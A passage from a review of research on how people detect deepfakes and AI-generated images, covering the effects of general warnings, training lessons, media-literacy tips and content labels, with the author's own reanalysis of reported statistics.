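People who see a warning directly above a video have good reason to think it is about that video. If participants reasoned like this, the warning worked as an item label, and a misleading one when the video was genuine. The results would then be weak evidence of the effect of reading a newspaper article about deepfakes a week earlier.

Ternovski and colleagues stress that the notice never called the clip fake and that people might hear the same words on a news programme. This answers an objection to the notice's wording, but not to its placement. They accept that people don't usually learn about deepfakes this way, but see an advantage in the bare notice because it separates the effect of the information from people's reactions to a particular news source.

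Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since they read a warning about deepfakes and then had to say whether a clip was one. Ternovski and colleagues tried to limit this by first asking whether the politician believed what he was saying and leaving the direct question until the end. The less direct measures showed the same pattern, though more weakly, and the question about Romney's record did not mention deepfakes, so participants were probably not just giving the expected answer. But these results don't answer the objection about placement, because anybody who took the notice for a label would also have changed their mind about Romney.

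Another weakness is uneven dropout in the first experiment. In the group that saw the real clip without a warning, 4.9 per cent did not finish, compared with 1.8 per cent in the other three groups. Ternovski and colleagues calculated their margins of error under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, and the effects remained. They are more cautious about generalising the results, because their participants were volunteers from an online panel, Romney is not a typical Republican, and they tested only one alarming message. They warn against concluding that any information about deepfakes would have the same effect.

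### A warning kept apart from the news

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, avoided the problem of placement by giving the warning before the news. In November 2023 they divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about political disinformation, in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a fake article and picture showing Vladimir Putin convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about art, in which the same tools produced a poem about a car made of potatoes and a matching picture. The control group watched nothing. Both videos had a calm narrator, and neither gave tips on spotting AI-generated content.

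All participants then judged eight news items, each with a headline and a picture. Four were genuine, and four were false items that the researchers had made with AI tools. Participants had to say whether each event had ever happened, so they could suspect a picture and still believe the news.

The disinformation video raised the odds of judging an item false by 16 per cent. If people had otherwise judged half the items false, they would now judge about 54 per cent false. There was no sign that the increase was limited to the false items. People could barely tell true items from false ones, and the video did not help, with a d′ of 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 in the disinformation group.

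The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is weaker than it first appears. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in a hundred experiments (p = 0.019). But this calculation assumes that nearly 7,200 answers are independent, although each person gave eight and some people were much more inclined than others to answer "false". Tulin and colleagues also calculated c for each person, which avoids this problem. As expected, the average was lower in the disinformation group (−0.22) than in the control group (−0.07), but the differences among the three groups could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

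It is unclear whether the art video also raised doubt. It increased the odds of a "false" answer by 11 per cent, which was not significantly different from no effect (p = 0.18) or from the effect of the disinformation video (p = 0.66). The average c in the art group was −0.19, close to that of the disinformation group. The paper gives the art group a d′ of 0.52, but this lies outside the reported confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38, so it is probably a misprint for a figure near 0.2.

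The two groups' comments on the videos differed more than their judgements. Most people who saw the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe, while most of the art group were unworried. Tulin and colleagues' results cannot show whether this fear made people doubt the news or whether learning what the tools can do was enough.

The negative values of c indicate a lean towards disbelief, which Levine has never seen in his own data on lies. They are weak evidence against Levine, though, because Tulin and colleagues used a pilot test to avoid items that nearly everybody would judge the same way, which may have removed the most believable genuine news.

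The effect was also much smaller than in the earlier experiments. Ternovski and colleagues' warning shifted ratings by 0.5 standard deviations for the fictional politician's real clip, 0.3 for the deepfake and 0.2 for Romney. A 16 per cent increase in the odds is equivalent to about 0.08 standard deviations. The placement of the warning may explain much of the difference. The experiments also asked different questions, and by late 2023 people had heard much more about AI fakes, so another warning may have had less effect.

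### A replication that only partly agrees

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) come closest to repeating Ternovski and colleagues' first experiment. In April 2023 they showed people in the United States a clip in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with a different man's face. Before the clip, some read a general warning that asked them to be aware of deepfake videos and briefly explained what these are, while others read nothing.

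The general warning did not make people more likely to think that the clip was a deepfake. If anything, warned viewers were less suspicious. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher ratings meant more suspicion, the deepfake averaged 0.27 without the warning and 0.18 with it, while the real clip averaged 0.33 without it and −0.18 with it.

Each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. For the real clip, however, the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.82 to 0.07 standard deviations, which excludes even the small shift that Ternovski and colleagues found with Romney. The two experiments therefore conflict on this point, and group size does not fully explain why. People may already have been more suspicious in 2023, since even unwarned viewers leaned slightly towards "deepfake". Secret footage of a man confessing in a bar may also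 look more suspicious than a campaign speech.

Yet the same warning made people less willing to believe the confession. When Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether the official was guilty, again on a scale from −3 to 3, the warning lowered the average answer from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real clip. People seem to have treated the video as weaker evidence without deciding that it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky see this as a sign of general cynicism about video and advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

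Clark and Lewandowsky's data do not clearly support such firm advice. Belief fell more for the deepfake than for the real clip. Among people who saw the deepfake, 86.5 per cent judged the official guilty because of the video without a warning, and 62.5 per cent did with one. For the real clip, the figures were 89.7 and 82.1 per cent. If not relying on the video counts as an answer of "fake", d′ rises from about 0.2 to about 0.6. This would be a real improvement in judgement, but the groups were so small that it could easily be due to chance, and their own test found no reliable difference between the warning's effects on the two clips. The experiment leaves open whether the warning caused blanket distrust or helped people a little.

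Some of the same researchers are more definite in a later paper, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). They summarise the research as showing that general warnings do little or nothing to improve detection and often reduce trust in all content. The claim about detection fits the experiments described here well, but the claim about trust is less secure, given how small the effect was in Canada and how mixed the results were in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment.

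Spearing and colleagues also cite an experiment with a more encouraging result. A warning that generative AI systems make mistakes did not by itself stop a misleading AI-written article from influencing readers. But it made a later correction more effective, and the two together removed the article's influence. A general warning may therefore prepare people for accurate information about a particular item, even if it doesn't help them spot fakes.

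### When the question is itself a warning

Researchers normally test whether people can spot a fake by asking them whether something is real, which tells them that it might not be. That is enough to move people out of the truth default. Tulin and colleagues cite research by Clare and Levine in which people who weren't prompted considered a message's truth less than 10 per cent of the time.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested what people notice when nobody has mentioned fakes. They divided about 1,080 people in the UK into three groups and showed them short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five genuine clips, and another watched four of these and a high-quality deepfake. They then asked both groups only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who saw only genuine clips, 34.1 per cent said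 yes, compared with 32.9 per cent of those who saw the deepfake, so the deepfake did not raise any extra suspicion.

The remaining group watched the same set with the deepfake, but learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five videos was fake. When asked to pick out the fakes, just 21.6 per cent chose only the deepfake. Forty-five per cent chose more than one video, so they wrongly rejected at least one genuine video. The rest chose a single genuine video.

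These figures make people look worse at the task than they were, because one mistake in five videos was enough to fail. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each video correctly 65 per cent of the time would get all five right only 12 per cent of the time (0.65⁵). Among people who picked just one video, 39.3 per cent picked the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

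The experiment also cannot show that the warning caused the false alarms. The unwarned groups answered a different question, and the words "at least one" encourage people to choose several videos. Lewis and colleagues call the evidence of wider scepticism suggestive, which seems right. To measure the effect of the warning, they would have needed a group that picked out fakes without being told any were present, and even then the task would have hinted that some were.

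People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something out of the ordinary, whether or not the set contained a deepfake. This looks like blanket distrust from earlier warnings, but Tulin and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in Canada, where people who had not heard of generative AI were more inclined to judge news false. People who have heard of these technologies may also differ from others in many ways, so we can't determine the effect of a warning from comparisons like these.

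*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) asked 210 people to judge whether each of 16 ten-second videos was a deepfake, as half of them were. One group first read a text about the harm that deepfakes can do and had to answer a question about it correctly before going on. A second group could win three pounds for a correct answer, and a control group had neither the text nor the money. The groups scored almost the same, averaging 9.3 correct answers with the text, 9.2 with the money and 9.1 in the control group.

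The text did not make people significantly more suspicious either. Across all groups, people called 67.4 per cent of the videos authentic, although the instructions had told everybody that half were fake. Köbis and colleagues think motivation had little room to rise, since more than three-quarters of participants rated theirs at 6 or 7 out of 7. People were also overconfident. They typically put their chance of being right at nearly 80 per cent, but their accuracy was 57.6 per cent.

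Awareness may still have an effect despite this result. Every participant, including those in the control group, knew the exact share of fakes, which is a much stronger warning than a text about possible harm. As expected, the awareness group also called slightly fewer of the 16 videos authentic, 10.4 compared with 11.0 in the control group. That gap of about 3.5 percentage points is close to the effect in Canada, but far too small to detect reliably by comparing 64 people with 74.

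If a test puts people on the alert, the effect should be most visible at the start. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) found that visitors to a public website for testing detection skills began by calling 63 per cent of images fake. This tendency to answer "fake" weakened after only a few images. The figures come from 15,205 people who each judged at least ten images, so sample size is not a concern.

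The mix of pictures makes 63 per cent an imprecise measure of visitors' early suspicion. Until May 2024, the website did not show equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, and three-quarters of the collection was AI-generated. Some visitors may have called most images fake because most of them were. The researchers checked that the uneven mix had not changed their accuracy results much, but the check they describe did not cover the tendency to call images fake. The early suspicion is still plausible, since people had come to the site to look for fakes.

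Li and colleagues' participants leaned towards answering "real", although most said that they choose "AI-generated" when undecided. Their confidence ratings for each answer are also hard to reconcile with that claim. Participants felt fairly or very certain about 51.8 per cent of their judgements of original images, 38.3 per cent for images that had been through social media, and 22.7 per cent for images that had been printed or shown on a screen and then photographed or scanned. If they chose "AI-generated" when unsure, they should have given that answer more often as their certainty fell. In the first round of the test they gave it less often, for about 36 per cent of the original images and 30 per cent of each of the other two kinds.

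### How long the effect lasts

None of these experiments measured how long the effect of a general warning lasts. Ternovski and colleagues' participants saw the warning and the clip together, and half of Tulin and colleagues' participants finished the whole survey within eight minutes. Both teams acknowledge this gap.

The closest evidence concerns teaching rather than warnings. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans learned to spot deepfake images. *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, a summary of the same work, reports that the benefit was weaker after two weeks. The effect of a general warning may not fade in the same way, because people may lose a skill by forgetting what to look for, while the message that fakes exist is easy to remember.

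Suspicion may change with circumstances. If visitors to the detection website did lean towards suspicion at first, that lean faded within minutes as they saw more pictures. Ternovski and colleagues found some evidence that people trusted political videos less before the 2020 US election than after it, although they had too few participants to be confident about such comparisons. Both findings suggest that a single warning might wear off fairly quickly.

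Outside the laboratory, people rarely get just one warning. Ternovski and colleagues note that heavy news coverage could have a larger effect than their single notice, and they call for experiments that vary how much warning people receive. Tulin and colleagues suggest asking people to donate data from their social media accounts. Researchers could then work out how often each person had seen warnings about AI, and whether a tendency to believe gradually becomes a tendency to doubt.

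## Teaching people to spot AI-generated images

General warnings do little to improve detection, probably partly because they give people nothing to look for. Tips, lessons and games do provide cues, so they could make people better at telling fakes from genuine images (higher sensitivity, d′), not just more likely to answer "fake" (a lower response criterion, c). Researchers have found both changes, often in the same experiment.

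### The signs that lessons teach

Most lessons describe mistakes that image generators make. Kamali and colleagues, who taught the US intelligence analysts, sort these mistakes into five kinds. Anatomical errors include merged or extra fingers and strange teeth. Stylistic errors include waxy skin and pictures that look like film stills. Functional errors include garbled lettering and objects that could not work, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. Some images break the laws of physics, as when a man brushes his teeth and his reflection holds the brush in the wrong hand. Sociocultural errors are scenes that are historically wrong or very unlikely, such as Pope Francis in a fashionable white puffer jacket.

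A sixth finger is better evidence that an image is AI-generated than waxy skin, which a retouched fashion photograph may well show too. Looking for sociocultural errors comes close to asking whether an event is plausible, which is a poor guide to whether a picture is genuine because many real news photographs show unlikely scenes.

### The same signs taught in different ways

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel tested five short lessons in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They recruited 1,200 Americans and kept 1,112 after checks on attention and honesty, which left about 185 in each of six groups. One group had no lesson. The others had one of the following:

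- **Written tips:** five hints, one for each kind of error.
- **Illustrated tips:** the same hints, each with a fake image and a sentence pointing out the error.
- **A game:** the same hints and images, with points for clicking on each error within 30 seconds.
- **Feedback:** five real and five fake images to judge, with the right answer after each but no explanation of the signs.
- **Background knowledge:** a paragraph on how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

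Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten fake and five real. Half of the fakes in the collection had gone viral. The table shows the results. Its d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Genuine images called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
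| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Background knowledge | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

Only the written and illustrated tips raised the detection of fakes by more than chance could easily explain. The illustrated tips raised it most, by 13 percentage points. They seem to have both improved judgement and made people more suspicious, since the ability to tell fakes from genuine images (d′) rose from about 1.28 to 1.49, while the bias towards calling images genuine (c) fell from about 0.35 to 0.09. If the tips had not affected answers on genuine images, the same gain on fakes would have raised d′ to about 1.65.

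Geissler and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. They used an equivalence test to check whether any difference between two groups was small enough to ignore, with a limit of five points either way. To pass, the whole confidence interval had to lie within that limit, but the interval for the illustrated tips ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2. By their own rule this result is inconclusive, and the best estimate is still the four-point loss they observed. That estimate is rough because each person judged only five genuine images.

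They then repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, this time registering their predictions and analysis in advance. The illustrated tips worked better than before. People who saw them caught 81.1 per cent of the fakes, compared with 68.5 per cent in the control group, and accepted 83.1 per cent of the genuine images, compared with 83.3 per cent. On these averages, d′ rose from about 1.45 to 1.84. The interval for genuine images ran from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 6.5, so a modest loss is still possible. Even so, this is good evidence that a short lesson can improve judgement.

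The game did worse in the repeat. Players caught 77.7 per cent of the fakes but accepted only 74.8 per cent of the genuine images, a loss that chance is unlikely to explain. Their d′ was about 1.43, almost the same as the control group's, but their c was about −0.05 rather than 0.24, which amounts to blanket distrust. The game used the same hints and pictures as the illustrated tips, so the content of the lesson can't be the reason. Perhaps players who have just looked for errors in five pictures that each contained one go on expecting errors everywhere. With fewer than 100 people in each group, though, the difference between the two lessons could be partly luck.

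In the first experiment, participants who saw the illustrated tips said they would share 6.3 per cent of the fakes they recognised, compared with 14.7 per cent in the control group. The repeat experiment found no such effect. In both experiments, people were more willing to share fakes they took for real than fakes they recognised, so a lesson that improves detection might reduce sharing indirectly.

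Feedback alone may need many more than ten examples to work. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people judged 128 faces and got feedback after each one. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants did not improve as they went along. Seeing examples of typical errors beforehand does seem to have helped, since participants who saw them did about ten per cent better than those who had not.

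### Training on faces

Many training studies use portraits from StyleGAN, a family of face generators built by training two networks against each other. One network makes faces, and the other learns to distinguish them from photographs. The first keeps improving until the second can no longer tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues tested 237 people in the United States on three sets of 32 faces, with half of each set real. Participants were trained before the second set and again before the third. One group learned to look for errors in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds. Another group was not told what to look for. Its members pressed a button and saw a synthetic face appear beneath three real faces of the kind it was supposedly made from. The third group did both kinds of training.

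After one training session, people caught 71.3 per cent of the fakes, up from 52.0, but the share of real faces they accepted fell from 64.0 to 59.2 per cent. After a further session, they caught 70.0 per cent of the fakes and accepted 56.8 per cent of the real faces. Calculated from these averages, d′ rose from about 0.41 to 0.79 after the first session and then fell to about 0.70, while c went from 0.15 to −0.16 and stayed there. The first session made people better at telling fakes from real faces but also more suspicious, and the second brought no further improvement.

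Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found a much smaller benefit. They divided 184 people into a trained and an untrained group, and the trained group ended up 2.79 percentage points more accurate overall. It improved on synthetic faces but got worse on real ones.

Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, might be expected to do better. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), super-recognisers and people of ordinary ability judged StyleGAN3 portraits one at a time. Some had no training, while others spent about five minutes looking at synthetic faces with notes on their flaws, such as a "middle tooth", and practising on ten faces with feedback.

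Without training, ordinary participants caught only 31 per cent of the fakes and had an average d′ of −0.49. A negative d′ means they called real faces fake more often than they did synthetic ones. Synthetic faces looked more real to them than photographs did, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. Training raised their detection rate to 51 per cent and their d′ to −0.07, which is no better than guessing. Among super-recognisers, training raised the detection rate from 41 to 64 per cent and d′ from 0.02, which is about chance, to 0.74, which shows modest skill.

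Both groups also became readier to say "fake", with c falling by about 0.35. The average d′ and c imply that ordinary participants wrongly rejected roughly 46 per cent of the real faces without training and 51 per cent with it, while the figure for super-recognisers stayed near 37 per cent. The super-recognisers seem to have used the new information without treating more real faces as suspect.

Gray and colleagues also showed people one real and one synthetic face together and asked them to pick the synthetic one. General suspicion can't raise the score in this task, because one of the two faces is always fake. Training still helped. Super-recognisers picked correctly 64 per cent of the time with training and 54 per cent without it, while ordinary participants did so 48 per cent of the time with training and 42 per cent without it. These gains are smaller than the increase in fakes caught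 in the other task, but they are a better measure of what people learned.

### Tips for judging news headlines

On social media, a fake image usually comes with a claim. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) tested media literacy tips with 1,012 Americans, who rated their belief in 40 headlines, each shown with an image, from 0 to 10. Twenty headlines were true and had real photographs, and the other twenty were false and had AI-generated pictures.

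Before the test, one group read specific tips for spotting AI images by looking for abnormal details, incoherent text, and a sharp foreground against a blurry background. Another read general tips, taken from Facebook's advice on false news, about being sceptical, noticing their emotions and checking whether images are authentic. A control group read nothing.

| Tips | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Median d′ |
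|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The general tips had much the same effect as a general warning. They lowered belief in both true and false headlines by about half a point and did not significantly raise d′. The specific tips lowered belief in true headlines by the same amount but lowered belief in false ones more, which raised d′, though only to 0.40. People who read the specific tips also spent about two seconds longer on each headline, which suggests that they were inspecting the pictures.

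The third specific tip may have caused some of the loss of belief, since ordinary portrait photographs often have blurred backgrounds too. But that doesn't account for the general tips, which had the same effect without mentioning blur. Both sets of tips began with a paragraph about misinformation, and both encouraged doubt. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* similarly reports that advice on spotting false news made Americans more sceptical of accurate cancer stories as well as inaccurate ones.

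Inoculation, the approach behind games such as *Bad News*, teaches people how manipulation works rather than which visual signs to look for. Geissler and colleagues doubt that this is enough for deepfake images, because people can understand why somebody would fake a picture and still be unable to see that it is fake. They do cite an experiment in which explaining how an image had been manipulated made people less likely to believe its message. Guo and colleagues cite work by Hwang, Ryu and Jeong in which tips about deepfakes and tips about disinformation in general reduced the credibility of a deepfake news report equally. That result alone doesn't show whether the tips improved judgement or only raised suspicion.

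### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues report the most encouraging result for genuine images. Their 32 analysts judged 40 images, listened to an expert for half an hour, and then judged 40 more. According to the published results, overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), and accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7). The gain on AI-generated images was only 4 points and could have been due to chance. If these figures were right, the lesson would have worked mainly by making analysts less suspicious of real photographs.

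However, the figures don't measure the effect of the lesson. The researchers split the images into two sets. Half of the analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. This is a sound way to cancel out differences in difficulty between the sets, but the published gain is one group's improvement minus the other's, and both groups had the lesson.

Suppose the lesson adds *t* points to accuracy and set A is easier than set B by *e* points. Analysts who take B before the lesson and A after it improve by *t* + *e*, and those who take the sets in the opposite order improve by *t* − *e*. The difference between these improvements is 2*e*, which depends only on how much the sets differ in difficulty. Their average is *t*, the effect of the lesson.

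The paper's regression results are enough to calculate this average. Each row of the table below compares analysts who judged a set before the lesson with those who judged the same set after it.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, all images | 72% | 78% |
| Set B, all images | 68% | 73% |
| Set A, real images | 67% | 71% |
| Set B, real images | 61% | 63% |
| Set A, AI-generated images | 78% | 87% |
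| Set B, AI-generated images | 77% | 84% |

The lesson therefore raised accuracy by about 5.5 points overall, about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones. The paper's results by forensic experience are consistent with this. Analysts with no experience gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. The groups were similar in size, so the average gain was about 5.5 points.

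The signal detection results in the paper average over the two orders, so they don't have this problem. d′ rose by 0.36, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003), and c fell by 0.12, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). The analysts became better at telling real from fake, and there is no sign that this came with more false alarms. But the claim that they improved mostly on real images is wrong, and a three-point gain among 32 people is hard to tell from no change.

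The same error affects the paper's most striking result, a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, and its check on five images that appeared in both the slides and the later test. The study also had no group that judged both sets without a lesson, so practice could have contributed, though probably not much. People who returned for more rounds of Pavão's test improved only slightly, and the control group in Geissler and colleagues' experiment did no better on fakes two weeks later.

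The analysts' written comments offer some evidence of what they learned. Before the lesson, 58 per cent of the comments explaining why an image looked AI-generated mentioned anatomy, and many were vague, such as "something looks off". Afterwards, 44 per cent mentioned anatomy, and some were specific, such as "chair seats don't levitate, usually". There were only 115 comments after the lesson, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

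### Why genuine images suffer in some studies

This table compares the results. Its values for d′ and c are again approximate, except those for the analysts, which are as published.

| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Genuine images called real | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one session | 52% → 71% | 64% → 59% | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | 61% → 74% | 84% → 80% | +0.21 | −0.26 |
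| The same tips, repeat experiment | 68% → 81% | 83% → 83% | +0.39 | −0.20 |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | 78% → 86% | 64% → 67% | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, example images | 42% → 56% | 78% → 82% | +0.50 | −0.10 |

Sensitivity rose in all five rows, but the results for genuine images range from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. Some of that spread must be chance, because the same tips led to a four-point loss in one experiment and almost none in the next. Still, the losses in the face studies recur often enough to need an explanation.

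Chen and colleagues blame the fall in acceptance of real faces on a lack of genuine examples in training. The group that learned only about errors trained entirely on synthetic faces, and its acceptance rate fell from 59.1 to 54 per cent between the first and second sessions. In the two groups that also saw real faces, it fell by only about one point. The pattern was strongest among people who had started with above-average scores. Among them, acceptance fell from 75.8 to 53.7 per cent for those who learned only about errors, and from 77.7 to 71.9 per cent for those who only watched faces being generated.

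This supports the idea that repeated lessons about errors alone build up suspicion, but it does not explain the loss after the first session. The group that only watched faces being generated saw plenty of real ones, yet it accepted just 56.9 per cent of real faces after one session, the lowest figure of the three. Results from other teams don't fit the idea well either. The analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, but did not get worse at judging real photographs. The illustrated tips contained no real images and caused no measurable loss in the repeat experiment.

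Geissler and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that headlines raise doubts unrelated to the picture. Somebody who has just read about misinformation may reject a true story because it sounds odd, even if its photograph looks genuine. This may well explain the half-point fall in belief that Guo and colleagues found after both kinds of tips. It can't explain the losses in studies of faces, where people saw no headline.

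Expertise does not convincingly explain the analysts' results. Before the lesson they were about as accurate as members of the public who had judged a larger pool of the same images, and those with the most forensic experience gained the least. The analysts may have been more motivated than online volunteers, and they took their time, averaging 27 seconds per image. But with only about ten analysts in each group, the results can't show much about who benefits.

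The training on genuine photographs seems more important. The expert warned the analysts not to rely on any single sign. The seven real images had flaws of their own, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. They also learned to look for anything in a picture that AI usually can't produce. Unlike a list of errors, this gives them a reason to accept an image as real.

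This is the most plausible of the explanations, but none of these studies tested it directly. Testing it would require giving some people the same lesson without the cautions or the flawed real photographs. Such cautions may not always be necessary. In the study by Li and colleagues, seeing a few examples improved participants' answers on both real and AI-generated images. However, those participants were strongly inclined to answer "real" at the start, so they may have had less suspicion to control.

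### How long the benefit lasts

Geissler and colleagues tested people again after two weeks, using new images. Among the 764 people who returned in the first experiment, those who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68.4 per cent of the fakes, compared with 63.5 per cent in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 77.5 and 68.9 per cent, a significant difference.

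The gain had therefore shrunk from 13 points to 5 in one experiment and from 13 to 9 in the other. The benefit seems more likely to fade over two weeks than to disappear, although the tests can't show how fast it fades. Acceptance of genuine images was 1.5 points lower than in the control group in the first experiment and 3 points lower in the repeat, but both differences could be due to chance. So it is unclear whether people forget the signs of a fake before they lose any added suspicion of genuine images.

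The effects of other training may last longer. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a short programme that still helped people tell real faces from AI-generated ones 20 days later. The evidence on written advice about false news conflicts. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* says the benefits appear to last for several weeks, while Kamali and colleagues cite Guess and colleagues' evaluation of Facebook's tips, in which the benefits did not last.

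Memory probably matters. Guo and colleagues found that, among people who read the specific tips, those who remembered them better were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, though the correlation was a modest 0.24. They point out that people with good memories may just be better at such tasks. Even if forgetting is the problem, reminders may not help. The second session in the experiment by Chen and colleagues brought no further gain in skill, and people who had learned only about errors accepted fewer real faces after it.

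### What happens as generators improve

Teaching people to look for errors can only help with images that contain them. In the headline experiment, only half of the AI-generated pictures had any of the three features described in the specific tips. Guo and colleagues warn that such tips may soon become obsolete, and note that some generators could already produce coherent text. An outdated tip could even do harm, since someone who has learned to look for garbled lettering may take clear lettering as a sign that a picture is real.

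Gray and colleagues expect training to help less as errors become less obvious, and they cite a precedent from passport fraud. Criminals can blend photographs of two people into one face so that both can use the same document. Training helped people spot these blends when the images had visible flaws, such as blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, the training had no effect.

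The results from Chen and colleagues are a little more hopeful. All their training images came from StyleGAN3 and had visible errors, but half of the fakes in the test were StyleGAN2 faces without obvious errors. The published averages imply that before training, people caught about 36 per cent of these cleaner fakes but also called 36 per cent of the real faces fake, so they could not tell the two apart. After one session they could do so slightly, catching about 59 per cent of the cleaner fakes and calling 41 per cent of the real faces fake. But this is an easy test of whether the skill carries over, because the two generators are closely related and learned from the same collection of photographs.

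Amy Dawel of the Australian National University and her colleagues use a newer method, which trains people to notice overall qualities of a face rather than errors. PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) lists six: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. According to Scientific American, generators build faces from patterns shared by the millions of pictures they learned from, so the faces tend towards the average and look a little too balanced and generic.

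The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent after less than an hour of this training, and that people in a second country improved just as much. AI hyperrealism may help explain such a large gain. Before training, ordinary participants in the study by Gray and colleagues could partly tell real and synthetic faces apart, but they mislabelled them, taking the synthetic ones for real. One possible explanation is that average faces seem familiar, and people mistake familiarity for authenticity. If so, people only need to learn that a bland, familiar-looking face is more likely to be synthetic.

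The risk for genuine images is different here. Some real people have symmetrical, unremarkable faces, and a viewer who has learned this rule may mistake their photographs for fakes. The method also depends on generators continuing to produce average faces. Dawel's team has shown that it works on StyleGAN portraits, but many of the most popular image generators now use a different technique, diffusion. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces and is trying to make the benefits last.

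## Labels and warnings on individual images and videos

With a label, viewers don't have to spot a fake themselves, so the label is as useful on a perfect fake as on a clumsy one. It also applies to only one item, so it need not make people doubt anything else.

Suppose a platform labels 60 of 100 fakes and, by mistake, 2 of 100 genuine pictures. Without examining the pictures, viewers could call every labelled one fake and every other one genuine. They would have a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 2.3, slightly higher than that of the volunteers in Kim and Kim's portrait test.

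Most large platforms rely on users to disclose realistic synthetic content, according to Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Several also read information that AI tools store in the image file, though taking a screenshot removes it. Detection software exists, but there is no clear evidence that social media platforms use it. Many fakes will therefore go unlabelled.

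The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, and Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, give August 2026 as the scheduled start of the Act's labelling duties. The European Commission has published a code of practice on marking and labelling such content, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*

Even an accurate label can have unwanted effects. People may take "AI-generated" to mean "false" or trust unlabelled items more than they should, and a fake may still influence them after they learn that it is fake.

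### Reading "AI-generated" as "false"

A label about how a picture was made doesn't show whether the accompanying claim is true, because an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story and a real photograph can have a false caption. People still partly treat the label as a judgement on the claim.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on text. They showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true, each either in its original wording or in a version ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the others rated how likely they were to share them, both on six-point scales. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered the ratings by 0.17 points, with similar effects on true and false headlines. Ratings of human-written headlines fell about as much when the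 researchers wrongly labelled them as AI-generated.

However, participants did not treat the AI label as equivalent to "false". It lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, whereas a label that called a headline false lowered them by 0.56 points. Without any labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, a gap about six times as large as the AI label's effect.

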